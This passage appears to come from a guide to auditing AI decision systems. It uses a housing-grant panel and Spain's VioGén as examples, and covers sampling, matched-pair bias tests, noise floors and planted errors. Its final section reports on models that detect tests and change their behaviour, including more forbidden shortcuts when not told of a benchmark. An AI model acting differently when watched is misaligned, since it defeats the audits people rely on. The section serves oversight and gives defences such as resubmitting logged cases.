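A random 200 of the 1,000 cases would include only about 16 of the panel's 80 overrides. The auditor can instead review all 80 overrides and a random 120 of the 920 cases in which the panel followed the advice. The reviewers would find the 38 harmful overrides and, on average, about 15 wrong decisions among the other 120 cases. Scaling those 15 up to all 920 cases gives 115, so the auditor would estimate 153 wrong decisions in total, close to the true figure of 156. Dividing the 53 errors found by the 200 cases reviewed would give an error rate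 of 27%, which is far too high because the sample includes every override but only some of the other cases.

This sample gives a margin of error of about 51 on the total, compared with 45 for a simple random sample. The small increase is worth accepting because auditors also learn which overrides were right.

Someone has to remove every trace of the advice from the files, including remarks such as "agree with system". The auditor can also check reviewers' consistency by including 20 files twice. If a reviewer changes their mind on four of them, that reviewer's disagreements with the panel deserve less weight. Reviewers may also share the panel's assumptions, for example about written tenancy agreements, so at least one reviewer should have experience advising tenants.

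### Matched pairs

Matched-pair tests were first used on employers. Researchers sent out identical CVs under different names, and White-sounding names drew more replies than Black-sounding ones. In 2024 Haim, Salinas and Nyarko used the same method to test language models' advice, with 42 prompt templates. Young and Matthews recount that the models gave worse advice when prompts used names associated with women or racial minorities, and the worst advice when the names were associated with Black women.

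Recent results are more mixed. In the larger of Young and Matthews' studies, 17 models in 24 configurations assessed six acute-pain cases and 50 cases written by clinicians. The researchers presented each case with eight patient identities, covering four races and both sexes, and changed nothing else. They either stated the patient's race and sex or gave only a name. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. When they corrected within each model separately, the few significant differences favoured Black patients.

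Other audits they review found larger effects. In their own earlier study of emergency triage, changing the patient's gender altered 9.9% to 43.8% of answers, depending on which of five models was used. Purkayastha and colleagues added demographic descriptions to medical exam questions, which changed 20.3% of answers across six models. But Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and varied only names in hiring, lending and medical triage, found no significant effect in any of 36 planned comparisons.

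Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Vohra and Ravikiran found that asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them could matter as much as the applicants' demographics. Tonneau and colleagues, using 14.8 million prompts, found that changing how prompts signal the same group membership could reverse the direction of the apparent bias. An auditor should therefore use the format in which the housing AI normally gives advice, and signal group membership in more than one way.

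Suppose the auditor takes 100 old housing files and changes only the applicants' names. The AI recommends a grant equally often for both sets of names. The auditor then replaces each written tenancy agreement with other documents that the rules accept as equal proof, and the AI recommends 12 fewer grants. An audit that tested only names would have missed this disadvantage to people in group B, who more often rent informally.

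A difference isn't always unfair. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In 33 of 36 combinations of model and business pitch, founders from elite universities received significantly more money. Facchini doesn't call this premium unfair, since it may have an economic justification. The housing test is easier to interpret because both kinds of proof are equal under the rules.

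### Repeated answers and the version in use

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it usually generates its words partly at random. Suppose the housing AI recommends granting one application 70% of the time under one name and 45% under another. An auditor who asks once with each name gets different answers 52% of the time (0.70 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.45). But asking twice with the first name also produces different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.70 × 0.30). Reporting the 52% as bias would greatly exaggerate the effect of the name.

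The noise floor is the rate at which a model's answers change when nothing else does. Young and Matthews cite Bellibatlu and colleagues, who measured noise floors of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models making clinical decisions. Given that range, the 9.9% figure for emergency triage could be pure noise, but the 43.8% figure probably isn't.

The auditor should therefore put each version of a file to the AI many times and compare the shares of answers that recommend a grant:

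effect of the trait = average over all files of (share of grants with the trait − share of grants without it)

Even 20 answers per name would leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a single file, so the auditor also needs many files. Repetition can't compensate for too few names either. If "Greg" is the only White male name in the test, the auditor can't tell whether the AI is responding to the group or to associations with that name. Facchini used three names for each combination of gender and origin and repeated every founder profile 25 times.

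The auditor also has to test the version the panel uses, with the same instructions and settings. In Young and Matthews' tests, the share of responses giving the White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Some configurations were the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Differences in serving software and prompt format may explain part of the range, but an audit of a vendor's demonstration copy might not show how the system behaves in the housing office.

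Audits also don't stay accurate for long. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and tried to test them again a year later. Their providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth was still available under the same date-stamped name, but its pattern of bias had changed significantly on exactly the same prompts. Its premium for elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

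That comparison rests on a single model, and Facchini's 2025 records don't confirm which version the provider supplied. Even so, audit results can quickly go out of date. Google began routing requests for one of the models tested in September 2026 to its successor less than four weeks later. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check. Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than at fixed intervals. The housing office could afford to repeat the five-day matched-pair test after each update, but not the whole audit.

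### Planting errors safely

A planted-error test deceives the panel for a while, so the auditor should get the members' consent first. The auditor tells them that some cases over the coming year will be tests, but not which ones. Each member sees their own results, while managers see only the panel's total, so nobody loses a promotion over a missed error.

The audit should put no applicant at risk. The auditor never alters the advice on a live application, and the software blocks any letter or tenancy offer in a test case. The office also needs to schedule about 27 extra hours of panel meetings so that the 80 test files don't delay real families. Someone outside the panel keeps the list of test cases and can stop the exercise if anything goes wrong.

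The timing of the tests affects the result. If all 40 wrong and 40 correct test recommendations arrived in one month, a third of that month's advice would be wrong, about twice the usual 16%, and members would probably notice. If the tests were spread over a year, the share of wrong advice would rise only to about 19%. The blind re-decision can supply realistic errors because it identifies cases in which the AI gave bad advice. Swapping files with another housing office prevents members from recognising their own old cases.

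The auditor can check whether members work differently because they expect tests. If their override rate on real cases rises from 8% to 11% after the announcement, the test probably overstates how many errors they normally catch. If the panel misses 70% of the planted errors, as in the earlier example, the office has to recheck recent refusals. It should set aside money for this before the test begins.

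### Interviews and the right of reply

Interviews can help explain patterns in the records. A panel member might say that the software shows the AI's advice in a large green box but puts the applicant's letter two clicks away. Asking about a particular case, with the file on the table, works better than asking whether the member relies on the AI. The auditor should choose applicants to interview at random and include some who received a tenancy, because people who volunteer are likely to have had a bad experience. Thirty interviews can reveal a problem but are too few to show how often it occurs.

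Before publication, the office gets a few weeks to correct factual mistakes and write a reply, which the auditor prints in full next to the findings. The office can't veto the report. Its reply may point out a flaw in the analysis, and if the office disputes a figure in print, it can reasonably be asked for the data behind its objection.

### VioGén, audited from outside

Eticas could not take most of these steps in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Spanish police use VioGén to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Officers record whether each of 35 risk indicators is present, and a weighted sum places the case at one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines what protection the police give the woman.

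Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, first asked Spain's interior ministry for information in 2018, and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. It offered a free, confidential audit, which the ministry never took up. In 2021 Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence, went ahead without the ministry's data. They used published studies, public court records of women killed by their partners, interviews with 31 women and a survey of seven lawyers.

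The published studies showed that VioGén's designers had set the cut-offs between risk levels partly according to the resources available for protection. A woman's assigned risk level therefore depends on police budgets as well as on the danger she faces. In 2021, about 13% of active cases were at medium risk or above.

The court records supported weaker conclusions. Of the women killed between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén, 126 had reported their partner to the police, and 71 of these had no protection order. Among those with children, 48 of 100 had received protection, compared with 6 of 21 without children. Eticas calls this a 44% difference and concludes that VioGén systematically gave women without children lower scores. The gap is 19 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22, so it could be due to chance. The records also contain protection orders, not risk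 scores, and Eticas acknowledges that the orders reflect judges' decisions as well as VioGén's. The records cover only women who were killed, so they can't show how many lives the system saved.

The interviews uncovered problems that auditors might have missed even with full access to the system's data. More than 80% of the women described difficulties with the questionnaire. Police often asked the questions soon after an attack, when some women were in shock and couldn't remember events clearly. One woman said that officers in her city refused to take her complaint. When she travelled to another city to report the same man, VioGén rated her risk as high. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network and warns that its results don't represent all victims.

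The audit's best-known figure is that officers keep VioGén's score in 95% of cases. The report cites a 2014 publication by Zurita Bayona for this figure, which therefore predates the version of VioGén that took effect in 2019. Eticas' summary page, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, lists it as one of the audit's own findings, and other writers have repeated this. The figure also can't show how often officers thought a score was too high, because they could raise a score but not lower it.

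Close agreement between officers and VioGén also does not show whether the officers were right to agree. According to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, the EU's data protection supervisor accepts that this agreement may reflect justified trust, but questions how much independent judgement remains. A news report in the AI Incident Database supports both views. It says VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall, but also describes a woman whose attacker killed her seven weeks after police accepted a low score.

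In a news report that Alliance for Hope reposted, Juan José López-Ossorio, who leads the ministry's research on gender violence and has published many of the studies of VioGén, replies to the auditors for the ministry, "If you don't have access to the data, how can you interpret it?" This is a fair criticism of the homicide analysis, but the ministry is withholding the data. He is wary of any external audit because he fears it could endanger the women in the system. Having auditors work on site at the ministry and take away only totals would greatly reduce that risk.

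Spain introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. The 95% figure and the 2022 audit results describe earlier versions, so an auditor would have to measure both again for VioGén 2.

### When the system behaves better for the auditor

Even an auditor with good access may not be testing the system used on applicants. The deployer can supply a better-behaved version for the audit. A language model may also respond differently if it detects a test, though a fixed scoring formula like VioGén's can't.

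Recent models often recognise that they are being tested and speculate about why, as Hsu and Arnesen note in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). Constantin reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's advice, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a model took forbidden shortcuts in 34% of attempts. This fell to 7% after the experimenter added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative.

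Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. That may explain peralice's result, since the added line hinted at the purpose. Both studies involved AI agents carrying out long tasks, so the effect on a housing recommendation could be much smaller.

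An auditor could look for signs of suspicion in the model's written reasoning, where the system provides it. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. This finding comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models.

Real cases from the log are a better safeguard, because the AI advised on them before anyone had chosen them for an audit. Suppose the auditor picks 200 logged applications at random and resubmits them. If the AI normally changes its answer in 4% of repeats, about 8 of the 200 new answers should differ from the log, and more than 14 would be rare. If 30 differ, and 25 of those are more generous than the original advice, the auditor is probably testing a different version or a system that behaves differently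 when audited. An ordinary update could have the same effect, so the auditor should compare version records before accusing anyone.

Logged cases also contain easy, difficult and unusual applications in their real proportions, which an auditor inventing test files would have to guess. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method relies on this advantage. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answers and has a new model answer instead. The frequency of bad answers is used to forecast how often they will occur after release, and OpenAI can later check the forecast against real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that this method estimates the frequency of problems better than traditional tests do, though those tests remain necessary for rare dangers.

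Outsiders seldom have access to users' conversations with an AI system, because they are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) investigates whether public chat records can replace them. Public records may help with auditing a general chatbot, but they contain no applications to a particular housing office, so that office's auditor still needs its conversation log.

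A deployer willing to swap the system could also alter the log. The auditor can guard against this by asking a random sample of applicants for their decision letters, if the letters state what the AI advised. A daily digital fingerprint of the log also helps, because the deployer would have to falsify entries the same day, before knowing which cases the auditor will check.
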